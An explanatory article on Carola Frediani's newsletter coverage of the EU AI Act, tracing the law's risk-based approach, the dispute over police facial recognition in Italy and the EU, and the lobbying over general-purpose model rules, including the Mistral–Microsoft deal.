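# Carola Frediani's coverage of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

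## The newsletter, the 2021 proposal and the risk-based approach

Carola Frediani was an Italian journalist and cybersecurity specialist who founded *Guerre di Rete* ("Network Wars"), a free newsletter about cybersecurity, surveillance and artificial intelligence. Frediani's coverage there included the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later, after long arguments over police use of facial recognition and over the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

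### Frediani and *Guerre di Rete*

Frediani, who came from Genoa and had a degree in literature, began in 2000 at Totem, the agency of Franco Carlini, one of the first Italian journalists to cover the internet, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Carola Frediani, pioneer of digital journalism*. She then reported on hacking and security for *La Stampa*, *Wired*, *L'Espresso* and others. In the summer of 2018, after eighteen years, she left professional journalism and in the same months launched the newsletter, as Basili (2026) recounts in *Ciao Carola*. She then worked in the global security team of Amnesty International's secretariat and later as an information security technologist at Human Rights Watch, building training programmes and writing guidance for staff in high-risk situations. Human Rights Watch (2026) announced Frediani's death on 3 June 2026, at the age of 51. Her commentary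 on the Act therefore ends before its main duties took effect.

Frediani wrote the newsletter in spare time, without sponsors or advertising, and readers funded it through donations. By March 2022 it had more than 10,000 subscribers and over 500 donors, according to Frediani in *Tracce di "cyberwar"* (2022). That month the project added a non-profit news site, GuerrediRete.it, with Cyber Saiyan, an association of security professionals. In *Gelo Mistral* (2024), Frediani reported more than 13,000 subscribers and announced *Digital Conflicts*, a twice-monthly English edition consisting mainly of material adapted from the Italian one. GuerrediRete.it also publishes other people's work, so an article there is not by itself evidence of Frediani's opinion.

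Basili describes the method as "slow journalism", which means explaining a story fully, with checked sources, instead of chasing daily news. An issue opens with one or a few long items that Frediani pieced together from several outlets and commented on. Shorter news items follow, each with its source, and then a reading list of links, usually without comment. A reader looking for Frediani's views has to check which part of an issue a sentence comes from.

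### How the Act became law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where member states' governments vote, then each draft changes, and the law passes only if both approve the same text. Their negotiators work out that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Most of the bargaining happens there, so reporters have to rely on leaked drafts and what participants choose to tell them.

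The proposal came out on 21 April 2021. *Intelligenza Artificiale, potenzialità e limiti del regolamento Ue* (Numerico, 2021) traces it back to ethical guidelines from 2019 and a 2020 policy paper on which the Commission consulted the public. Digital Watch (2021), a newsletter on internet policy, wrote at the time that the rules could become a global standard but that "a long journey" would come first. The governments took until December 2022 to settle their common position. They worked from the Consiglio dell'Unione europea's *Proposta di regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2022), which their permanent representatives in Brussels had sent them on 25 November.

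Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and reached a political deal with the Council on the night of 8–9 December. It approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024. Cirone (2024) mentions that the text still had to go to the lawyer-linguists, the officials who make sure that a law has the same meaning in every EU language. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

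After the Act entered into force, its rules began to apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025, and the legislators gave companies until August 2026 or later to prepare for most of the rest.

### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts artificial intelligence systems by what people use them for and attaches heavier duties to more dangerous uses. Lawyers call this its risk-based approach. The same pattern-matching software can fall under strict rules in a recruitment office and under none in a photo album.

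The top level covers uses that the law bans outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in some unrelated part of life. The 2021 proposal also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The next level is high risk, which includes software that screens job applicants. Companies may sell and use these systems only if they meet a list of requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties. For example, a customer-service chatbot has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as the AI in a video game, is minimal risk and gets no new duties.

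Most of the law's text and cost concern high-risk systems, though the bans get more press attention. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device, or if it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers areas such as education, employment, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The line between high-risk and other systems has proved hard to draw. In May 2026, after months of delay, the Commission was still publishing draft guidelines on it, as L'Indipendente reported in *La Commissione UE pubblica le prime linee guida* (2026).

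Take a firm that sells software for ranking CVs, and a supermarket chain that buys it. Hiring is on the list. The final Act lets some listed systems out, for instance those that only carry out a narrow procedural task such as converting files into one format, but a tool that profiles people can never use that exit. A CV ranker does exactly that, so the software is high-risk. (Under the 2021 proposal there was no exit, and every listed use counted.)

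Most of the obligations then fall on the seller, which the Act calls the provider. Before putting the software on the market, the firm must identify the harm it could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and reduce that harm to an acceptable level. It must also examine the training data for bias. If the software was trained on ten years of a company's hires, and most of them were men, it may well rate women lower, and the firm must check for this and correct it. The firm must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give the buyer instructions that state how accurate the tool is and where it tends to fail.

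Article 14, which a presentation from the Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center reproduces in Italian, also requires the firm to design its high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A recruiter using the CV ranker must be able to understand the ranking well enough to distrust it, and to overrule it. The firm then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. No outside inspector looks at hiring software before it goes on sale. After that, the firm must keep monitoring the tool's performance and report serious incidents. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

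The supermarket chain, the "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put trained staff with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. An applicant it rejects on the basis of the ranking can ask for an explanation of the software's role. How far an employer's duties go beyond this is less clear. Peluso (2025) calls them "uncertain" in the title of *Diritti fondamentali, rischio, autoreferenzialità, obblighi datoriali (incerti) nell'AI Act*, and looks to the duty to monitor the system for a clearer basis.

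A 2026 EU amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The regulation kept the four levels of risk.

### Can a product-safety law protect rights?

The CE mark in that story is the same one that appears on toys and lifts, because the Act follows the EU's common system of product rules. AgID (2026), the Italian government's digital agency, places the Act within this system, called the New Legislative Framework. The law sets general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer shows that the product complies.

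Critics objected from the start that this product-safety approach suits lifts better than fundamental rights. Engineers can test whether a cable holds its stated load, but whether a CV ranker treats women fairly depends on the measure of fairness chosen, who applies, and what the recruiter does with the list. Engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to settle such questions, yet a provider that follows the official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. It is also odd to treat harm to a right as a risk to be reduced to an "acceptable" level. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, complained the day after the proposal that fundamental rights should be at its core "rather than considered after competition and industrial policy". It added that some uses of AI are harmful in themselves, which better documentation would not change.

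The 2021 text was especially open to this criticism because it offered little to the people affected by AI systems. It regulated sellers and, more lightly, users, but gave rejected applicants no right to complain or to receive an explanation.

The Commission's answer was partly about cost. Strict rules for all AI software would burden thousands of firms whose products threaten nobody, and Marini Balestra (2022) describes reserving the tougher rules for high-risk systems as a way to avoid that. Another argument was that a law regulating a particular technique would become outdated along with it, whereas hiring and policing will still be recognisable in twenty years. The EU's powers also favoured this approach. The Union has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but it has a broad power to harmonise the rules of its single market, and the Commission based most of the proposal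 on that. The Act was also meant to work alongside data protection and anti-discrimination law, which continue to apply to the supermarket chain whatever its software vendor has signed.

These are good reasons for regulating uses, but they do less to justify letting the vendor of a hiring tool assess its own compliance. On that point the critics had the stronger argument, and the legislators partly accommodated them. The final Act contains a right to complain to a supervisory authority, a right to an explanation, and a duty on public bodies and some private ones to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most listed high-risk systems. That last duty does not apply to ordinary private employers, and vendors can still assess their own hiring tools. Peluso still finds no clear balance in the adopted law between the interests it was supposed to weigh.

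Regulating by use has another weakness, which few people saw in 2021. It works only if someone can say what a system is for, and the proposal had no rules for foundation models, which buyers can adapt to almost any use.

### What *Guerre di Rete* made of it in 2021 and 2022

No comment by Frediani on the proposal has been found from 2021 or 2022. The newsletter issue most likely to contain one, N.103, has not been found either. N.102, *#FacebookLeak* (2021), is dated 11 April, ten days before the Commission published the proposal, and N.104 followed on 2 May.

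Frediani's N.104, *Quel video su Regeni* (2021), mentions the proposal only near the end. The long opening item examines a propaganda video about Giulio Regeni, the Italian researcher murdered in Egypt in 2016. Later items cover India's orders to social networks to delete critical posts, a ransomware attack on the Washington police and the arrest of the alleged operator of a bitcoin-laundering service. The AI proposal appears in the reading list, under the label "AI/UE", as a link to an article by the journalist Fabio Chiusi on the Italian site Valigia Blu. The line beside the link describes a text that could change history "o quasi nulla" ("or almost nothing").

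The line neatly summarizes where things stood in the spring of 2021, when the scope of the bans and the list of high-risk uses were still open to negotiation. However, it reads like the article's headline, and Frediani added nothing to it. The link suggests that she thought Chiusi's piece was worth reading, but it doesn't show whether she agreed with Chiusi or what she thought of the risk-based approach.

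Two other entries in the same issue mention technologies that the proposal would have regulated, though Frediani did not connect either entry with the new law. The next link in the list is to a *Wired Italia* article about a "lie detector" for Europe's borders; the Commission had put lie detectors for migration control on its high-risk list. The other entry is a short news item about members of European parliaments who had held video calls with a man they took for Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Frediani reported the suspicion that the impostor had used a deepfake. The proposal would have required people who use AI to make such videos to label them, with some exceptions.

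## The fight over remote biometric identification

The most contested ban in the 2021 proposal concerned remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Unlocking a phone with a face does not count, because the owner knowingly takes part and the software checks only one claimed identity. The rule went through four versions in three years, and in 2026 the Italian government was in dispute with Brussels over what the last version permits.

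### A camera in a station

In real-time identification, the police connect a camera, for example in a large railway station, to facial recognition software. The software finds each face in the picture, converts it into a string of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those of people on a watch list. If two templates are similar enough, it alerts an officer. In retrospective identification, the police later run the same comparison on the recording, usually to identify someone in it or to trace where a known suspect went.

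Even a low error rate produces many false alerts in a large crowd. If 100,000 people pass through the station in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, officers receive 100 false alerts. If it also correctly flags the only two passengers on the watch list, 98% of the alerts are still wrong. Officers can dismiss many of these by looking at the pictures, but they will stop some innocent passengers. Even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan all 100,000 people to find the two, which is what rights groups mean when they call live identification mass surveillance.

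### SARI and the Italian moratorium

Italy already had facial recognition systems when the Commission published the proposal. The police had acquired one called SARI (Italian initials for "automatic image recognition system") in 2017, and the city of Como installed facial recognition in 2020, as Laura Carrer recounts in *Black Box*. One version of SARI compares a still photograph with a police database. Another, SARI Real Time, was meant to search live video for faces on a list.

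On 16 April 2021, five days before the Commission's proposal, the Italian data protection authority announced that it had rejected SARI Real Time. It found that the system had no legal basis and that its design would amount to a form of mass surveillance, according to a digest by EDRi that Latella (2021) circulated on an Italian mailing list. A government can meet the first objection by passing a law, but the second is harder to meet because any live system scans everyone in view.

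The Italian parliament then suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places. Agnoletto, in a thesis at the University of Padua, traces this moratorium to Law 205 of 3 December 2021. Parliament has since extended it to 31 December 2027. The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, reported the extension in a release from the coalition that campaigned for it. The moratorium stops a cinema or a supermarket from installing such cameras, but it is much looser for the state. Police may use the technology if the data protection authority approves, and judicial authorities may use it in their investigations without that approval.

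### The Commission's ban and the Council's exceptions

The Commission's text prohibited the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, and to counter an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to find suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence covered by the European arrest warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency the police could start before asking for approval.

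The third exception covered much more than the terrorists and kidnappers usually mentioned, because the arrest warrant list also includes fraud. The Commission's text would have let a member state allow police to scan every passenger in the station to find a suspected fraudster facing up to five years in prison. Searching the recording the next day counted as a high-risk use, which police could carry out if they met the Act's general requirements. The ban also left out private companies, so a shopping centre could match faces live if it complied with data protection law and the high-risk rules.

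EDRi responded within a day that the proposal identified the harms of biometric mass surveillance but did not resolve them. The Hermes Center, quoted by the Italian research centre Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (2021), made the same complaint more sharply. It called the text self-contradictory because the Commission permitted some forms of surveillance that it recognised as incompatible with fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities went further than either group. In a joint opinion, which Orlando (2021) dates to 21 June 2021, they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces "in any context". Latella, in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, quotes their list of features, which includes faces, gait, voice and keystrokes. Their ban would have covered companies as well as police, and recordings as well as live video.

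The Council of member state governments moved in the opposite direction. Its common position of December 2022 kept the Commission's structure but enlarged the exceptions. Threats no longer had to be imminent, and threats to critical infrastructure or health now qualified. The exceptions also covered any other offence punishable by at least five years in prison, as defined by each member state. The Council excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act altogether.

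### Parliament's full ban

In October 2021 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against biometric surveillance by the police. L'Indipendente's *Il Parlamento europeo si muove contro la sorveglianza biometrica* (2021) contrasted Parliament's stance with the discretion that the Commission had left to governments.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a complete ban on real-time identification in public places, including by police. guidoscorza.it's *N. 141/2023* (2023) reported that two amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, which would have let police use it in particular circumstances, both failed. Parliament then passed the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This vote only set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, although L'Indipendente's *AI Act* (2023), the source of these figures, described it as definitive approval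 of the law. The majority is a poor measure of support for the biometric ban because members were voting on the entire Act.

Parliament also restricted retrospective searches. Police could analyse recorded footage only with a judge's prior authorisation, and only for a targeted search connected to a serious crime that had already taken place. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) welcomed the protection against live facial recognition but said members had missed chances to strengthen other parts of the text.

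The governments' case for live identification rested on situations in which searching recordings afterwards would be too late. If a man has abducted a child and is heading for a train, a camera that recognises either of them at the ticket barrier may let police stop him before he leaves. The same applies to a suspected terrorist on the way to an attack. Police officers already look out for wanted people using photographs, and software can do this in more places at once. Governments could add that a judge would check each request.

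To search for a missing child with remote biometric identification, the police need cameras and software installed before the child disappears, in all the places where the child might turn up. The exceptions limit whom the police may look for, but not how many passengers they scan while looking. Once a system is running, it is also easy to add another purpose. In *Schedatura e Riconoscimento Facciale* (2025), the journalist Carrer warns that retrospective use of SARI could develop into live use, and that secrecy lets the police change their procedures unobserved.

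The governments were right that retrospective searches are no substitute for live identification in an abduction. Their answer to the problem of permanent infrastructure was weaker. Outsiders in Italy can hardly test how much the technology helps. Carrer contrasts SARI with the live system used by Essex Police in England, who publish their impact assessments and results, including the number of suspects found. In Italy, according to the Hermes Center, the authorities have repeatedly invoked state secrecy in response to the campaigners' requests for information.

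### The final Article 5

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks over three days, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Ai Act, sulle regole per l'intelligenza artificiale raggiunto l'accordo in Europa*. On biometrics, they returned to the Commission's model of a ban with exceptions but narrowed the exceptions.

Article 5 of the Act now allows police to use real-time identification in public places for three purposes:

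- to search for missing persons, or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape, terrorism or drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

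Before each use, the police need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. In a justified emergency they may begin without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data and the results. They must also limit the search in time, place and target, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and register the system in an EU database. A member state that wants to use the exceptions must first pass a national law, and it may choose a stricter rule or allow no exceptions at all.

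Retrospective identification falls under a looser regime. The Act treats it as high-risk and sets extra conditions in Article 26(10), according to a memorandum published for a July 2026 hearing by the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament. When police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. Untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person are unlawful. Under either regime, police may not take a decision that harms someone solely because the software reported a match.

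| Version | Live matching in the station | Searching the footage the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Banned for police, with exceptions that include suspects in 32 kinds of offence | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Council, 2022 | As above, with wider exceptions for threats and other offences carrying five years | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Parliament, 2023 | Banned for everyone | Allowed only for serious crimes, after a judge's authorisation |
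| Final Act, 2024 | Banned for police, with exceptions that include suspects in 16 kinds of offence | Allowed as a high-risk use, usually with authorisation within 48 hours |

Under the compromise, the police may no longer scan the station live for the suspected fraudster, because fraud is not among the 16 crimes. They may still search the recording for the same face the next day. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the legislators did not specify how long a delay makes a search retrospective. That omission matters more as searches of recorded video become faster.

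On the day of Parliament's final vote, *The EU AI Act* (2024), a statement by campaigners critical of the law, blamed lobbying by industry and law enforcement for a text "full of loopholes, carve-outs, and exceptions". On live identification, this is too harsh if the law is compared with the 2021 proposal, whose list of offences was twice as long, but it is fairer if compared with Parliament's position, especially on recorded footage.

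In January 2025 Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, reported that France had led a campaign for exemptions in the Council's closed meetings. Il Sussidiario, an Italian news site, summarised the finding as an opening to mass surveillance, in the name of public order, with the very tools that the law was supposed to restrict. The governments' 2022 position had already shown that they wanted wider police powers. The journalists added who had pushed hardest, including for the exclusion of national security, which remained in the final Act. The exclusion has a sound legal basis, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but a government could try to escape Article 5 entirely by describing the monitoring of a protest as a matter of national security.

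No known issue of *Guerre di Rete* discusses any version of the biometric rule, SARI Real Time or the Italian moratorium, so Frediani's view of this part of the compromise is unknown. In N.182, of 1 March 2024, the only part of the Act Frediani discussed was its rules for large AI models. Street surveillance did interest her. The subtitle of N.212, *OpenAI, giù la maschera e verso l'IPO* (Frediani, 2 November 2025), mentioned an item on facial recognition in the street and described the United States as accelerating in surveillance technology, but both concern American practice.

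### Italy's decree and the warning from Brussels

The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025. The authorisation rule for retrospective searches has not yet taken effect because it is one of the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Stringhi (2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Until the rule applies, police searches of recordings depend on data protection law and national rules such as the Italian moratorium. As of March 2026, Italy had no law to activate the exceptions for live use, so the Hermes Center concluded that no Italian police force should be using live identification.

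The government sought to change this with a draft decree on police use of AI, which it sent to the Senate on 24 June (Governo italiano, 2026). Article 8 would permit live identification in the cases the Act allows, with authorisation from a public prosecutor. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, objects that in urgent cases the police could begin after merely informing the prosecutor, even orally, and that an authorisation could last fifteen days and be renewed for fifteen more.

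Article 10 caused the larger dispute. It would let the police collect the biometric data of people passing through sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums or public events, and keep it for seven days in case someone commits a crime there. In a station, for example, the software would convert every passenger's face into a template on Monday, before any offence, so the police could search the templates on Tuesday. The government argues that collection and recognition are separate stages and that recognition would happen only after a crime (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*).

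This argument may keep Article 10 outside the ban on live identification, since nobody compares the faces with a watch list in real time, but it does not answer the objection to mass collection. A template made from a face to identify its owner is already biometric data, and EU data protection law lets police process such data only where strictly necessary. It is hard to see how processing the faces of a whole crowd under no suspicion could meet that test. The Italian data protection authority asked the government to state that analysis may take place only after a crime, and found the definition of the places too broad. The Camera dei deputati's *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), one of the submissions to parliament, asked for the whole article to be removed.

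A Commission spokesperson said at a press briefing at the end of July that the Act prohibits real-time identification in public spaces, with strictly limited exceptions, and that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements. This was a political warning and not the start of legal proceedings. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, announced an urgent question asking what the Commission would do about the decree.

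The Italian cabinet nevertheless approved the decree in August, but the text had not yet been published in the Official Gazette when Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* examined it. The approved version requires the police to remove images and data they collected without authorisation, but the government has not precisely defined the scope of one exception.

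## General-purpose models, lobbying and the final deal

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member states' governments adopted their common position on the Act. ChatGPT writes poems, computer code and job references, so regulators could not classify it by a single use. In 2023 most people called the large model underneath it, trained on broad data, a foundation model. The final Act calls it a general-purpose AI model.

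### A model without a purpose

If the firm that sells CV-ranking software stopped training its own system and built the ranker on OpenAI's GPT-4, it would still have to deal with bias in the ranking, because hiring is a high-risk use. But some of that bias might come from text that OpenAI chose and the firm has never seen. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm would have been responsible for that bias even though it could not check the text. OpenAI could check it, but might have had no duties, since it could say that it never sold a hiring tool.

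The governments had recognised part of this problem in their December 2022 position, which extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, some lawyers wanted to regulate only finished products. Others wanted rules for the whole production chain and compared a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which other companies build into what they sell to the public.

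### GPT-4 and the ethics teams

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, and Microsoft dismissed the ethics and society team in its AI division as part of 10,000 job cuts. Frediani (2023) treated the two events as one story in *Ciao GPT-4, arrivederci team sull'etica AI* (N.155, 18 March), writing that companies were leaving their ethics teams behind like "useless ballast". She acknowledged that Microsoft still had an office that wrote rules for responsible AI, but the dismissed team had the more practical job of applying the principles to product design.

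Frediani's main complaint about GPT-4 was secrecy. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and amount of computation out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Frediani described this as total obscurity about information crucial for judging such technology. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, she argued that other ethical assessments depend on transparency. She also attacked the common Silicon Valley idea that technology advances like a force of nature. In her view, this idea hides the decisions of particular companies and leaves politicians to repair some of the damage when it is already late.

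In the same issue, Frediani also quotes an unnamed critic who attacks self-regulation. She probably sympathised, since she took the passage's heading, which calls for "more open and participatory approaches", from the same critic. N.155 never mentions the AI Act, but it shows that Frediani cared about disclosure by model developers eight months before this became the most disputed part of the negotiations.

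She was also suspicious of companies that asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In *Spie, Telegram e software anticensura*, Frediani (2023) described the strategy as sitting down to write the rules together "before others can intervene". She also cited the *Washington Post*'s observation that Altman's proposed standards did not include transparency about training data. The hearing concerned American law, but a month later *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the European Act while Altman toured world capitals calling for global rules.

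### From Parliament's rules to codes of conduct

Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on the developers of foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. They would also have to check their data for bias, limit energy use, write documentation for firms building on the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The rules also applied to open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models.

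Until October, the negotiators seemed likely to finish quickly, according to Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023). They were moving towards stricter rules for only the most powerful models. But at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. L'Indipendente (2023) warned a week later that the dispute could undo the work already done.

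On the day of that meeting, Frediani was speaking at a journalism festival in Varese, in northern Italy. Another speaker, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, stressed that Europe would regulate AI through laws, not "agreements or codes of conduct". According to VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023), Frediani described the past year's debate as very polarised between hype, some of it commercial, and the fear that AI systems could escape human control, which AI researchers dispute. She wanted a more open debate, free of both excesses. The article quotes no opinion from her on the Act or on foundation models.

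About a week later, the three governments proposed codes of conduct in a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short description of a model's capabilities, limits and testing. The EU would impose no fines at first and would consider them only after repeated breaches. Germany wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and not the technology, according to LUMSA's *News on foundation models (e.g., ChatGPT)*. Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, part of a digital rights campaign, said self-regulation "must be stopped at all costs".

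### Competitiveness, open source and access

The European developers Mistral AI, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had much to gain from the governments' proposal. Their case was mainly about competitiveness. Testing and documenting a model costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size, so strict rules would hurt a start-up far more than Microsoft or Google. If the start-ups failed, Europe would depend on American models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, still makes this argument, warning in a later appeal by the company that reliance on foreign technology will weaken Europe's influence and security.

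Mistral also defended open source. It argued that outsiders can examine and test a model they can download, which is impossible with GPT-4. It also argued that a developer who gives a model away cannot track what thousands of strangers do with it, so it would be unreasonable to hold the developer responsible for everything they do.

Critics pointed to the companies' access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI so far that year. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The figures do not show whether the meetings changed the text, and the Commission favoured stricter rules for models than France and Germany did.

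The argument about costs was a good reason to spare small developers, but a much weaker one for sparing all developers, including OpenAI, as the three governments' proposal would have done. The proposal would also have left the CV firm with no enforceable right to the information it needs from the developer.

### The December deal and the two-level rule

At the end of November, Digital Watch (2023) considered the chances of finishing the Act on 6 December slim, but the talks that began that day produced a deal. The negotiators settled the outline of the model rules first and then spent much of the remaining time on police use of biometrics. The deal also covered the definition of AI, transparency and supervision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). A new AI Office inside the Commission would oversee the large models, while national authorities would handle most other systems.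 Fortune (2023) reported that technology lobbyists and digital rights groups had criticised the result by 11 December. The governments approved the final wording unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to a Camera dei deputati briefing for Italian members of parliament.

For models, the negotiators chose two levels of duties. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, whatever their size. The developer must:

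- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors who have opted out of having their work used for training;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters and architecture is exempt from only the first two duties.

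Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Open-source models at this level lose their exemption.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. A common way to estimate that figure is

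training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the computer adjusts during training, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling either number gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it, and doubling both gives 2.4 × 10^25.

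The threshold was high for Mistral at the time. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. By the same formula, the company would have had to train the model on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 24 times as many as in the example.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. The legislators therefore let the Commission place a model trained with less computation in the stricter category, and let a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not belong there. They also kept a small part of the three-country proposal by letting developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties are binding whether or not developers sign it.

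### "Gelo Mistral"

No known issue of *Guerre di Rete* covers the December deal. Frediani's next known discussion of the Act is in N.182, of 1 March 2024, titled "Gelo Mistral" (roughly "Mistral chill"), a pun on the cold wind that the company is named after. The same issue reports that Parliament had withdrawn the badges of Amazon's lobbyists in a dispute over warehouse working conditions, not the AI Act.

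On 26 February Microsoft and Mistral had announced a multi-year partnership. Mistral would become the second company, after OpenAI, to offer its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and the two would develop new models together. Microsoft would also invest €15 million in Mistral, compared with the roughly $13 billion it had put into OpenAI. The investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. At Mistral's December valuation of about $2 billion, it would buy less than 1% of the company. The Commission said it would examine the deal.

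The sum was small, but the announcement caused outrage in Brussels because of what Mistral and the French government had said during the negotiations. Frediani pointed to the role of Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral. According to *The Economist*, which she quoted, a draft of the Act could have forced Mistral to reveal its data "recipe". With Macron's backing, O coordinated a Franco-German effort against the disclosure provisions, which were "duly" removed.

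The angriest comments in the issue come from Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss. Zenner told Euronews that people in Parliament were furious because the French government had argued for months that European companies should be able to grow without American or Chinese help. Zenner said Mistral had warned that it would have to work with companies like Microsoft if it did not get its way, then got everything it asked for and worked with them anyway. Zenner called this "simply ridiculous".

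Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had followed the negotiations closely, asked whether Mistral was already discussing the deal with Microsoft while it presented itself as a European champion, and how much the French government knew. Frediani translated most of these remarks but replaced his harshest suggestion with dots. In the full comment, copied to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, Bertuzzi wrote that if the talks did overlap, the affair "might be a masterclass in astroturfing", meaning corporate lobbying disguised as an independent cause. He added that the big American companies had gone quiet near the end of the negotiations because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

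Frediani also reported the government's denial. Marina Ferrari, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, said France had not known about the talks.

In June, Bertuzzi (2024) reported an answer to his first question in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had described "some months of work" on the investment, which overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules. The overlap supports the charge that Mistral was not candid with the legislators. It does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign, since Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, nor does it show what the French government knew.

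Frediani was less indignant than the people she quoted. She wrote that the partnership was "not so unpredictable", partly because Mistral mixed technology and politics, French and American. Its three technical founders had come from Google's DeepMind and Meta, and it had Silicon Valley investors as well as a former minister. But she found it understandable that some politicians felt deceived, since such a deal takes a long time to arrange and the AI Act negotiations were still going on in December.

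Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, gave Jacobin (2024) a more general explanation, that the concentration of the technology sector lets the largest companies "co-opt or neutralize" any challenger in AI. Both accounts fit a later deal. In 2026 Mistral signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in Europe, according to O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand in *La Machine #86*.

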